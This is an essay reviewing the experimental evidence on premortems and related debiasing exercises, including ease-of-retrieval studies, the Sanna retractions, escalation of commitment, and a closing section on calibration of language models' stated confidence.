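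The claim has grown as others have repeated it. EFCOG says the technique increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study in American health clinics, cites the 1989 research as showing that prospective hindsight "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". That describes a finding about forecasting, but the original result was a count of explanations.

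In the 1989 study, people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain rather than possible. Certainty therefore probably explains the extra reasons better than the imagined move through time that gives prospective hindsight its name. The result doesn't show whether announcing that the plan has failed also gives people permission to voice doubts.

### What a premortem does to confidence

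*The premortem* calls the academic literature on the full technique thin. Dickinson made a similar point in 2018, contrasting a handful of experiments with the 278,000 results from a web search.

In the experiment most relevant to self-assessment, *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some students did a premortem, some listed pros and cons, some listed only cons, some wrote a critique, and the rest formed a control group. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions to the problems, and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group.

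The comparison with listing cons is the most useful because both groups were asked to look for faults, so the larger fall probably comes from the declared failure. Veinott and colleagues also credit the certainty of the failure, along with the focus on reasons for it. But with about 36 students in each group, "twice" is a rough estimate.

Premortems may also lower ratings simply by suggesting failure. If asking for a contrary reason can work as a hint, as Fischhoff and colleagues worried, telling people that the plan has failed is a much stronger hint. A student could lower her rating because she had thought of a serious flaw, or because she had just spent several minutes imagining that the plan had failed, and both would look the same in the averages.

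Dickinson describes the result as a reduction in overconfidence, but the experiment cannot show that. Nobody carried out the flu plan, so the students may have been too confident in it at the start, or about right. Every student also judged the same plan, so the experiment could not show whether a premortem lowers confidence in all plans equally or lowers it more for worse plans.

A small change to the design would have made this possible. Half the students could have received a sound plan, and the other half the same plan with a serious fault, such as a vaccine order that arrives after the peak of the outbreak. If a premortem lowered confidence from 80% to 60% on both versions, it would be working like a hint. If confidence fell to 75% on the sound plan and 45% on the faulty one, the students would be responding to the fault.

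The rise in confidence after the students proposed solutions is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It would be justified if the solutions repaired the faults the premortem had exposed. But the premortem group's confidence had fallen furthest, so it had the most room to rise again, and a solution doesn't make a plan safer until someone carries it out.

In *Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether a premortem's effect depends on imagining failure. Their 53 students read an imaginary email from the university's computing department that reported a possible security breach and gave everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that this plan would succeed and how well they understood it. Some then imagined that the plan had completely failed and gave reasons. Others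 did what the researchers call a promortem, imagining that it had completely succeeded, and a third group did an unrelated filler task. Everyone then rated the plan again.

Confidence fell more after the premortem than in the other two groups, and the reported effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations. The promortem group, who explained an imagined success, did not differ reliably from the control group. In both exercises, people treat the outcome as certain and look back on it, so those two features do not lower confidence by themselves. They seem to do so only when the imagined outcome is a failure. The promortem students resemble those in Koriat and colleagues' experiment who wrote a supporting reason and barely changed their minds.

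Ratings of understanding followed the same pattern as confidence, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If the difference is real, explaining a failure may make people notice how little they know about a plan, much as listing unknowns did for Walters and colleagues' participants.

In a second experiment, 43 students did the premortem either alone or with a group stage in which they worked on reasons and solutions together. Keysor and colleagues expected the groups to lose more confidence, but they did not. The F statistic on the poster doesn't match its p-value, probably because of a misplaced decimal point, but the difference is far from significant on either reading. Keysor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that working in a group does no harm, but a sample of 43 is weak evidence for that. An experiment of that size would reliably detect only a difference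 of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the whole effect of the premortem in the first experiment.

Students without a group stage lost about as much confidence, which is still mildly encouraging for people who assess their work alone. However, permission to voice doubts could have had little effect in this study, because the students were judging an email from the computing department and had no colleague or boss to offend.

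### Better reasons, or only more of them

Gallop tested the quality of the reasons, which Mitchell and colleagues had not done, in a doctoral dissertation titled *How to Catch a Black Swan*. The results also appeared in a 2016 article with Willy and Bischoff. The 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. Gallop randomly assigned them to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan and recommend changes to it. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

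A panel of senior academics scored each team's work without knowing which technique the team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and a change to the plan counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and usefulness. The scenario came from a historical project that had run into serious dangers its planners had missed, so the panel could also check which teams had found them. Gallop calls these dangers black swans because they were hard to predict and potentially catastrophic.

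Premortem teams produced significantly more quality risks and more effective changes to the plan, and they were better at finding the black swans. The black swan result comes closest of any in these experiments to Klein's "correctly identify", because those events did happen in the historical project. Plausibility scores are weaker evidence, since a panel can rate a risk as plausible even if it would never have happened.

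The test was small, with 101 people forming only about ten teams for each technique, and all of them worked on one scenario. Gallop also compared two whole procedures. If the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote alone before they spoke, while the brainstormers talked from the start, so writing alone may have produced much of the advantage. A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas found that people brainstorming in groups produce fewer unique ideas than people working individually. The same objection applies to Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa's 2009 experiment, in which, according to Dickinson, 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms identified more and better fraud risks with a premortem than by brainstorming.

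Researchers at Michigan Technological University twice compared the premortem with considering the worst-case scenario, a stricter test because both methods direct people to failure. In the first experiment, 72 members of university organisations individually assessed their group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods, although the kinds of reasons did. In the second, 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons than those who considered the worst case. Groups also proposed more solutions than individuals.

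The premortem's advantage shrinks, and in one experiment disappears, when the comparison group also has to think about disaster. A worst-case exercise lets people be pessimistic and directs their attention to failure, so it may differ from a premortem only in not stating that the plan has already failed. That statement may help more when people are judging an unfamiliar plan than when they are judging their own group's, but two experiments with different plans and participants can't settle this.

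EFCOG has the largest collection of real premortems. Its guide covers 39 sessions held over nearly eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. Participants identified 1,232 risks in total. Sessions took about three hours and yielded 32 risks on average, ranging from 11 to 60. Project teams later went through their activities one at a time to look for more risks, then drew up formal risk registers. Of the 425 risks in these registers, 313 (74%) had come from the premortems. The later reviews found about the same proportions of major, moderate and minor risks as the premortems had.

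EFCOG concludes that a premortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques. The 74% figure doesn't support this, because the premortem came first and caught the obvious risks, so the later review could add only those that remained. Reversing the order on half of the projects would have been a fair test. The guide reports no comparable counts for brainstorming, nor whether the projects finished on time or any of the risks occurred.

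### How the plans turned out

The best evidence that a premortem improves results comes from a study on an obstacle course. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on 48 members of Michigan Tech's officer-training programme, who worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem before half of the challenges and its usual way of evaluating a plan before the other half. With the premortem, teams made significantly fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer to finish the course. A fuller analysis a year later covered 52 cadets and reached the same conclusions.

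Because each team used both methods, differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. The errors were also actual mistakes people made while carrying out plans they had just criticised. But the comparison was with business as usual, so any fresh prompt to re-examine the plan might have helped. The challenges were also short, and the cadets could apply their ideas almost at once. A company that does a premortem in January for a product due in December could neglect its list over the following eleven months.

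*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams as they made games over a year. The teams rated their designs, did a premortem early on and revised their plans. On average, they found 17.8 separate reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as too many levels or branching paths, but surprisingly few teams made their games simpler.

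Roose and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show whether teams without a premortem would have done worse. It does suggest a weakness in the revision step. A team can write a remedy beside each problem without changing its plan, and if the plan already contains too much work, 17 remedies may add more. This makes the rebound in Veinott and colleagues' experiment look less justified, because students there became more confident after proposing solutions that nobody had to carry out.

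Dickinson reports that Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) used premortems with 187 undergraduates in six classes. Team members became better at taking one another's perspective, early on and throughout the semester, and the teams acted on what they found to improve their results. Perspective-taking might have improved because the exercise changed how people talked to each other. If so, the benefit came from having permission to speak up rather than from foresight.

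The largest recent test, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), looked at individuals and their own goals in three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football (708), set themselves a health goal (615), or estimated how many of 20 anagrams they would solve (85). The researchers paid for good results in all but the health study. Some participants imagined that things had gone badly and listed at least two reasons. Comparison groups explained an imagined success, explained an outcome not described as good or bad, or did no such exercise. Participants could then try to improve their prospects, for example by researching the teams or changing a prediction.

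The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it made no difference to whether people took action. Each of the three main studies had more than 600 participants, so chance is a less convincing explanation for this null result than it would be in the smaller experiments. A better explanation may be that people who did a premortem were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather.

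## How the exercise goes wrong when people judge their own work

People who blame an imagined failure on luck at least accept that they might fail, but the exercise may also make someone surer of her plan. Suppose she tries to list ten reasons why her project might fail. She writes three straight away, thinks of a fourth after a while and then gets stuck. She has four more objections than she began with, but because she struggled to find more, she may conclude that there can't be many left.

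### When reasons are hard to find

People judge partly by what comes to mind and partly by how easily it comes, and the two can lead to opposite judgments. Psychologists call the influence of ease the ease-of-retrieval effect. Schwarz and colleagues introduced it in 1991 by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who had to recall twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to reach twelve. The pattern reversed when people could blame the struggle on supposedly distracting background music.

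Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, applied the idea to Fischhoff and Slovic's remedy for hindsight bias, which is to explain the outcome that did not happen. In the first experiment, 56 students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers then told some students that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had won, and asked them to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won. Students who were told no outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning on average. Those who listed two ways for the losing side to win gave it a 45% chance, which was not reliably different. Those asked for ten, who managed 6.7 on average, gave it a 24% chance.

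In a second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the winner was to win if they hadn't known the result. The average was 48% among students who had heard no outcome and 58% among those who had heard it and listed nothing. It was 54% among those asked to list two alternatives and 68% among those asked to list ten. The harder students found the listing, the more predictable the victory seemed to them (a correlation of 0.78). Listing two alternatives did not significantly reduce hindsight bias, so the experiments are better evidence that a long list does harm than that a short one helps.

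Sanna and Schwarz tested the explanation in a 2003 follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, which asked people for four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing twelve again increased hindsight bias, except when people blamed the difficulty on their own ignorance of the subject, where the trend was in the opposite direction. If I can't think of ways for the other team to have won because I know nothing about football, I can't conclude much about the game from my failure. Someone judging her own project is unlikely to blame ignorance, since she probably thinks she knows the project better than anyone.

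Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, studied how people judge their own prospects by asking 227 psychology students about a real exam, either 28 days before it, a few minutes before it or just after they learned their grades. Some students were first asked to list three or twelve things that might lead them to do well, others were asked for three or twelve that might lead them to do poorly, and the rest listed nothing. Students asked for twelve wrote 9.9 on average and rated the task much harder than those asked for three.

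Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their likely success at 8.2 on average on an 11-point scale. Those who listed three reasons they might fail averaged 6.9, but those who listed twelve reasons they might succeed also averaged only 7.0. A few minutes before the exam, students who listed nothing averaged 7.0, while those who listed twelve reasons they might fail averaged 8.0.

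The largest differences were in students' predictions about their studying. Sanna and Schwarz averaged the number of days before the exam that students expected to finish studying and the number of days they expected to spend on it. Students asked just before the exam reported what they had actually done.

| When students answered | What they listed first | Combined estimate (days) |
|---|---|---|
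| 28 days before | Nothing | 4.4 |
| 28 days before | 3 reasons for failing | 1.1 |
| 28 days before | 12 reasons for failing | 4.5 |
| 28 days before | 3 reasons for succeeding | 4.7 |
| 28 days before | 12 reasons for succeeding | 1.4 |
| A few minutes before | Nothing | 0.3 |

On these figures, listing three reasons for failing removed most of the students' over-optimism, and listing twelve removed none of it. The combined estimate is an odd measure, though, because it averages two kinds of answer as if they meant the same thing. A student who plans to finish a week early is optimistic in the usual sense, but one who plans to study for a week may be worried.

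If the result is right, many premortems require too much, including EFCOG's, which has a long period of silent writing. A team can pool its lists, so nobody needs to produce twelve reasons, but a person working alone would have to struggle to come up with them all herself.

### The record behind the exam study

There is good reason not to rely on these three papers. Sanna left the University of Michigan in May 2012, several months after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, reported "odd statistical patterns" in his work, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). By January 2013, journals had retracted eight of his papers. The last was about feelings of ease in judgments of the past, a subject close to that of the hindsight experiments. According to the retraction notice, reprinted in Retraction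 Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013), the data were invalid and Sanna alone was responsible. Retraction Watch also reported that *Psychological Science*, which published the exam study, had retracted a different paper of his, on cooperation.

The psychologist Uli Schimmack examined the unretracted papers on ease of retrieval that Sanna had co-written, including the 2002 and 2003 hindsight papers, in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on his blog Replication Index. Nine of the papers' results had gone into a meta-analysis, and all nine effects were larger than one standard deviation. Schimmack calculated that chance was very unlikely to explain why Sanna's effects were so much larger than other researchers'. He also wrote that nobody had credibly replicated the studies.

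The exam study was not among those nine, but its effects are larger still. Students who listed twelve reasons for failing gave study estimates 3.4 days higher than those who listed three. That is about 2.8 standard deviations, judging by the error variance that Sanna and Schwarz reported. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random student from the twelve-reason group would have given a higher estimate than one from the three-reason group about 97 times in 100. It is hard to believe that nine extra lines on a form could have so uniform an effect on students' plans.

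Schwarz replied in the comments on the post. He had planned the hindsight experiments with Sanna, who ran them at the University of North Carolina, and he saw no reason to think the patterns would fail to replicate, since they matched those in many other studies. He argued that the theory predicts the direction of an effect, and that its size will vary with the topic and the people. That is a fair reply to a complaint about size alone, but it doesn't restore confidence in data collected by someone with eight retractions. The case then depends on whether the other studies hold up.

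### Larger tests of the effect

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies from 142 papers. They left out the exam study because it reported too few statistics. In experiments of the standard design, being asked for few rather than many examples had an average correlation of 0.25 with the predicted judgment, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful results, reduced this by up to about a third. They concede that the true effect may be zero for outcomes a further step removed from the feeling of ease.

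They also found that people's ratings of the task's difficulty accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something besides difficulty seems to contribute. For instance, people asked for many examples may also think of more examples that point the other way. In the standard experiments, the effect was smaller when people judged themselves than when they judged others. Theory predicted the opposite, because people's feelings should tell them more about themselves than about others.

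Schimmack reanalysed the same data in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). Weingarten and Hutchinson's correction had given small studies as much weight as large ones, and seven data points from groups of fewer than ten people strongly influenced the result. When he gave larger samples more weight, the corrected effect fell to 0.006, practically zero. He then collected 128 published tests of his own. Of these, 83% had reported a significant effect, but he estimated from the pattern of results that only about 8% would have done so if researchers had published every test they ran.

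Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions, and Schimmack concedes that a few large samples now dominate his first estimate. Large new experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on what journals chose to print. One project repeated 12 experiments on a national sample of Americans. According to Replication Index, the only one that failed to replicate was the 1991 study of assertiveness, which was repeated with 1,323 participants. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) also failed to reproduce the effect, with 661 participants, in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*.

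Groncki and colleagues also ran three experiments on eyewitnesses' confidence, which is closer to the self-assessments that premortems are meant to improve. In one, 343 people identified the person they thought they had seen, then gave either a few or many reasons for their choice. In the other two, with 350 and 312 people, participants gave few or many instances of a weak or strong memory. The number they had to give did not affect their confidence.

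Schwarz's main objection to Schimmack's analysis was that it confused the number of examples requested with the feeling of difficulty. If a request for twelve examples doesn't feel hard to a study's participants, the theory makes no prediction. But in three of Groncki and colleagues' four experiments the longer list did feel harder, and judgments still did not change. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) reports the same result in two preregistered experiments with 392 people. In the first, participants saw made-up brand logos alongside pleasant and unpleasant words, recalled either one or four of the words, and rated the brands. Recalling four words felt harder than recalling one but did not affect the ratings. The words did influence ratings more among people who found recall easier, but those people may simply have remembered the words better.

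Schwarz and Schimmack do agree that the effect should be stronger when people know little about what they are judging. Schimmack found the more convincing studies in areas such as the prices in an unfamiliar shop, and Schwarz gives people's ignorance of the Gurkha war as one reason the hindsight effects differed from most. So a person assessing work she knows well is probably at little risk. Someone planning her first project of a kind might be at more risk, but no sound experiment has shown this. Koriat and colleagues' results also count against a general rule that long lists backfire, because in their most successful procedure people had to give every reason they could find, on questions to which many didn't know the answer.

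### More risks and lower estimates

The best evidence that a longer list can make people more optimistic comes from software development. Jørgensen (2010), in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, ran four experiments with a total of 180 professionals. He based his hypothesis partly on the exam study, which he called perhaps the strongest evidence for the effect, but his data are independent of Sanna's.

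In each experiment he randomly split the participants into two groups, which listed different numbers of risks before judging a project. In three of the experiments, developers read a specification for a small software system, listed risks, estimated how many hours they would need to build the system and rated their chance of success. In Experiment A, one group listed the three most important risks and the other listed "the most important risk factors", with no number given. In Experiments B and C, one group named a single risk. The other group spent at least five minutes thinking about what had gone wrong on similar jobs and at least five more on what could go wrong in this one. In C, that group also rated the probability and severity of each risk.

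Experiment D used an outcome that the people judging it could not affect. Project managers at a conference judged whether the next year's conference would be a success, which Jørgensen defined as at least 200 participants, 90% of whom found it at least acceptable. One group listed three risks, and the other listed as many as they could in five minutes.

The table shows the short-list group's figures first, then the long-list group's. Estimates and chances of success are medians, and the numbers of risks are averages.

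| Experiment | Participants | Risks listed | Estimated hours | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 → 3.0 | 160 → 150 | 80% → 80% |
| B | 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 → 3.4 | 120 → 80 | 80% → 85% |
| C | 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 → 4.1 | 316 → 200 | 70% → 80% |
| D | 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 → 7.9 | – | 55% → 70% |

In experiments A to C, the group with the longer list gave the lower estimate. That group was also more confident in all four experiments, although in A the median confidence was equal and only the spread of the answers differed. The higher confidence is especially surprising because a lower estimate leaves less room for trouble, which should make people less sure of keeping to it.

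Taken one at a time, the differences are weak. Even on one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, the p-values for confidence were 0.10, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3, and those for hours were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.09. Jørgensen argued that four results in the same direction support one another. A standard method of combining k experiments, which turns each p-value into a z-score, makes this precise:

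Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k.

For confidence, Z is (1.28 + 0.84 + 1.64 + 0.52) / 2 = 2.14 (one-sided p of about 0.016). For hours, it is about 1.56 (p of about 0.06). Together, the experiments are fair evidence that the longer list raised confidence and weaker evidence that it lowered estimates of hours. One good experiment with 200 developers could answer both questions.

Before Experiment C, four companies had built the same system from nearly the same specification, taking a median of about 700 hours. Both groups' estimates were far too optimistic by comparison, and the group that listed more risks was further off. Three of the four companies had overrun their own estimates by much more than 25%. The long-list group gave a 20% chance of an overrun greater than 25%, and the short-list group gave 30%.

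The risks the developers named make this more troubling. The three most common were changing requirements, extensions to the database, and the difficulty of connecting the new system to the organisation's existing databases, which turned out to be a major cause of the real overruns. Every developer in the short-list group named one of these three risks, and most of those in the long-list group listed one first. Many of them knew what could go wrong and still gave estimates less than half as large as they should have been. A premortem can therefore identify the right risk and still fail when someone has to estimate its effect.

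Jørgensen offers several explanations for the effect of the longer list. One is the difficulty of finding the last item, as in the exam study. Another is that the last risk a person thinks of affects how she sees the whole project. Developers who listed several risks usually began with the worst, and they rated 15 of the first risks as high severity but only three of the last. Someone who has just written "a colleague might be off sick" may feel that the project is safer than someone who stopped at "the databases may not connect" does. The added risk can only make the project more dangerous, but people don't form their impression of a list by adding up its risks.

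Jørgensen's remaining explanation is an illusion of control, in which working through the risks makes people feel that they have mastered them. The developers' self-ratings fit this. Before Experiment A, about 70% of each group rated themselves good or very good developers. After the exercise, 74% of the long-list group and 64% of the short-list group rated their ability to build this system that highly. The corresponding figures were 79% and 60% in Experiment B, and 76% and 68% in Experiment C. Jørgensen did not think that his experiments could rule out any of the explanations.

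He had chosen simple specifications so that more time on risks would be unlikely to reveal anything important. In a real premortem, the extra reasons may include a serious problem that nobody had mentioned, as in Klein's laptop story, and then a longer list should lead to a better estimate. The developers also knew that nobody would build the systems, and in Experiment A they spent only 10 to 20 minutes on the task. Every group made a list, so the experiments show only that a longer list may leave people more optimistic than a shorter one. Confidence could have fallen in both groups compared with making no list, as it did in the basic premortem trials.

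As a remedy, Jørgensen suggests adding time for each risk to the estimate. The developer first estimates the hours the job would take if nothing went badly wrong. She then lists the risks, adds the expected extra hours for each one, and adds a margin for risks she hasn't thought of. If the basic job would take 200 hours, connecting the databases might add 150, changing requirements 80 and the unknowns 70, for a total of 500. Listing another risk can now only raise the total. Jørgensen had seen experienced project managers work this way but had not yet tested it.

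The method raises every project's estimate according to how many risks its team writes down, so a careful team with a sound plan may end up with a higher estimate than a careless team with a bad one. The added hours can separate good plans from bad only if they reflect how likely each risk is and how much time it would take up, which people also have to judge.

### Pessimism about other people's plans

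Difficulty and the order of a list could mislead people whatever they are judging. People judging their own work also have a stake in the answer, which may make them discount the problems they have just found.

Newby-Clark and colleagues published five experiments in 2000 that asked people how long they would take to finish a task. People normally predict from something like a best case, so the researchers had some of them first describe a pessimistic scenario, either alone or with an optimistic one. This did not change their predictions or make them more accurate, and people rated the pessimistic scenarios as less plausible than the optimistic ones. But people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long someone else would take.

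Suppose a man has to write a report. He imagines an optimistic story in which he finishes on Thursday, and a pessimistic one in which he falls ill, the data arrive late and he finishes the following Wednesday. When asked for a date, he says Thursday. If a colleague had told him the same two stories about her own report, he might have told her manager to expect it on Monday, taking into account the pessimistic story that he ignored when predicting his own date.

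The exam study, in which listing three reasons for failing cut the students' estimates from 4.4 days to 1.1, is hard to reconcile with these experiments. The results don't directly contradict each other, because describing a scenario is different from listing reasons. But where they differ, Newby-Clark and colleagues' work deserves more weight, given the problems with Sanna's record.

The experiments suggest that someone with no stake in the plan should read the list. A premortem helps to some extent, because the team discusses everyone's reasons, but its members usually all want the project to go ahead. EFCOG's outsider, the "wild card", is better placed to judge the list. People working alone could try to treat the plan as a colleague's, though these experiments don't show that they can.

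Weinstein and Klein had reported similar trouble with health risks in 1995. Most people think they are less likely than their peers to suffer a given illness or accident, which can't be true of most people. In four studies, the researchers tried to reduce this bias, for example by drawing attention to relevant risk factors or by having people list things about themselves that made the problem more likely. None of the methods worked consistently. Some methods that did the opposite, drawing attention to what made people safe, increased the bias.

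Koriat and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry, with contrary reasons helping a little and supporting ones hardly at all. With health risks, favourable thoughts were the ones that could still change people's judgments. A list of reasons why one might have a heart attack is more threatening than a general-knowledge question about the Sabines, and people may defend themselves by finding reasons why each item doesn't apply to them.

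The most encouraging result on self-serving judgment comes from a simulated lawsuit. In an experiment that Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff reported in 1997, participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in an injury case with up to $100,000 at stake. They predicted what a judge would award and then tried to settle, with legal costs mounting if they delayed. Both sides read the same file, but plaintiffs typically expected a larger award than defendants did. Listing the weaknesses in their own case cut the average gap between the two predictions from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

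The same researchers had tried other remedies without success. Telling participants about the bias did not narrow the gap, just as warnings had failed against anchoring and hindsight. Having them write the best possible case for the opponent may even have widened it. Arguing the other side's case may not be the same as admitting the weaknesses of one's own. A plaintiff can write an essay for the defence as a debating exercise and remain sure that the judge will reject its arguments, but listing the flaws in her own case makes her admit them.

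The exercise may have worked for litigants but not for health risks because of the information people had and how long they had held their views. Both sides in the mock case had a file with the same facts, and participants had held their roles only for the length of the experiment, so they could easily find the weaknesses when asked. People judging their chance of a heart attack had no such file and had spent their lives thinking well of their own habits. The practising lawyers studied by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues fit neither group neatly. They had real files but had already spent months on them, and giving reasons why they might fall short did not lower their confidence.

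The litigation result measures agreement between the two sides more directly than accuracy. If a plaintiff expects $45,000 and a defendant expects $23,000, both might move to $34,000 when the judge's figure is $20,000. They now agree, but the defendant's prediction is much worse. Agreement is still valuable in a lawsuit because it saves both sides the cost of a trial. In a self-assessment there is nobody to agree with, so the exercise is useful only if it improves accuracy.

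### Failures outside one's control

A premortem makes it harder to dismiss bad news as implausible, since the leader announces the failure as a fact. People can still protect themselves through the causes they choose. In *Problems with Premortems*, participants who did a premortem blamed circumstances rather than their own skill or effort. Their share of outside causes was higher than that of other participants, especially those who explained an imagined success. Gandhi and colleagues call this self-serving attribution, the habit of taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure.

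Someone who explains an imagined failure by writing "I was unlucky with injuries" has no reason to do more research before she picks her team, so she has nothing to change when she reaches the premortem's revision step. The poster doesn't test this link directly. It shows more outside causes and no extra action across the groups, which could mean that outside causes discouraged action or that people saw little they could do.

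Blaming circumstances may also be reasonable. Someone predicting the results of basketball playoffs can't stop a star player from twisting an ankle. People can also blame circumstances without being vain. Someone who has just set herself a goal presumably means to try, so if she has to imagine failing and explain why, the flu or a crisis at work would seem a more plausible cause than her own laziness. She may sincerely overestimate how hard she will try.

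The drop in confidence is also hard to judge. Gandhi and colleagues measured confidence in several ways, including asking participants to rate it from 0 to 10, guess which quarter of the group they would finish in, and estimate how many anagrams they would solve. These measures cover both overestimation and overplacement. But the poster, which refers to "(over)confidence", reports only that confidence fell and doesn't compare it with participants' actual results. We therefore can't tell whether confidence fell more among those who went on to do badly.

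The work appeared as a conference poster in 2021 and in conference proceedings in 2022, but not as a full journal paper. Its studies were large and preregistered, which makes it more reliable than most of the small trials of the premortem. However, its argument depends heavily on how the researchers coded reasons as within or outside people's control, and a short report gives readers little way to check that coding. For example, missing a training session because of a late meeting could be coded either way.

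The lawyers studied by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also rarely mentioned their own skill or preparation. One could instead ask people what they did, or left undone, that caused the failure. McDermott's closing question, about what each person can do, comes close to this. The change would probably produce more reasons that people could act on, but not necessarily a better estimate, because people asked only about their own mistakes will leave out other causes of failure, such as bad weather.

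### When the project is already failing

Premortems usually take place at the start of a project, before anyone has invested much money or pride in the plan. Self-assessment gets harder once the project is under way and going badly. People then tend to keep investing in it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

In Staw's classic 1976 experiment, business students played executives who had to divide research money between parts of a company. When the part that had been backed did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more new money than students who had taken over someone else's choice, though both groups saw the same poor results. Having made the original decision seems to have given people a reason to prove it right, and in a self-administered premortem the person who made the decision has to come up with the reasons against it.

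In 1992 Simonson and Staw compared ways to reduce escalation. People put less additional money into a losing choice if they had set in advance a minimum result below which they would change course. They also invested less if a failure would reflect less badly on them, or if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. These remedies either give people less to defend or commit them to a course before they have anything to defend, and listing reasons for failure does neither by itself.

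Dickinson's second premortem, halfway through a project, would come when the team has the most new information about what is going wrong but has also begun to have something to defend. Simonson and Staw's minimum results suggest that the team could prepare for this in the first session. Klein's software team, which worried about slow laptops, could have agreed at the kickoff to switch to the faster shortcut if the original algorithm still took more than ten minutes by a set date. On that date, the team would only have to time the program.

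## Asking a language model to argue against its own answer

A language model has no career or savings that depend on its answers, so it lacks some of the motives that lead people to defend their own work, but it is still overconfident. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on several kinds of question, including trivia, school science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% right. That nine-point gap is about the same as the one Koriat and colleagues found in their students.

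The gap depends on difficulty. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got only 58.6% right. On the science questions and reading passages, which they found easy, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Michael and colleagues measured this more precisely with LifeEval, a test in which a model guesses the age at which someone of a given sex who has reached a given age will die, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year range, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much less than it should have.

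An instruction that lowered every confidence figure by nine points would close the average gap across the tests. On LifeEval, it would cut the overconfidence for the one-year range from 24.6 points to 15.6, but raise the underconfidence for the twenty-year range from 11.5 to 20.5. To help on both, the instruction would have to lower confidence on hard questions and maintain or raise it on easy ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that prompts for self-criticism might improve calibration, citing studies of people by Lord and colleagues and by Walters and colleagues, but they didn't test any such prompts.

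### What an objection adds

A model that lists objections to its answer draws them from the same fixed network that produced the answer, so it gets no new information unless it can also run a search or a program. The exercise can still help if the model answered too quickly to use everything its network stores. Suppose it answered that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Its objections might include the fact that the Australian parliament sits in Canberra, which should lead it to reject Sydney. If it had answered Canberra, it might have objected that Sydney is larger and better known, which is true but irrelevant. Because the model can produce an objection in both cases, the exercise is useful only if it lowers the model's confidence more for Sydney than for Canberra.

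There are reasons to doubt that arguing against its own answer will make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the models it examines. When the researchers substituted a different answer, these components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration, although the paper describes them as only part of the system that produces the stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A measure based on the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. These models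 therefore have some information about their own errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Objections might bring it out, but only if the stated confidence responds to what the objections contain.

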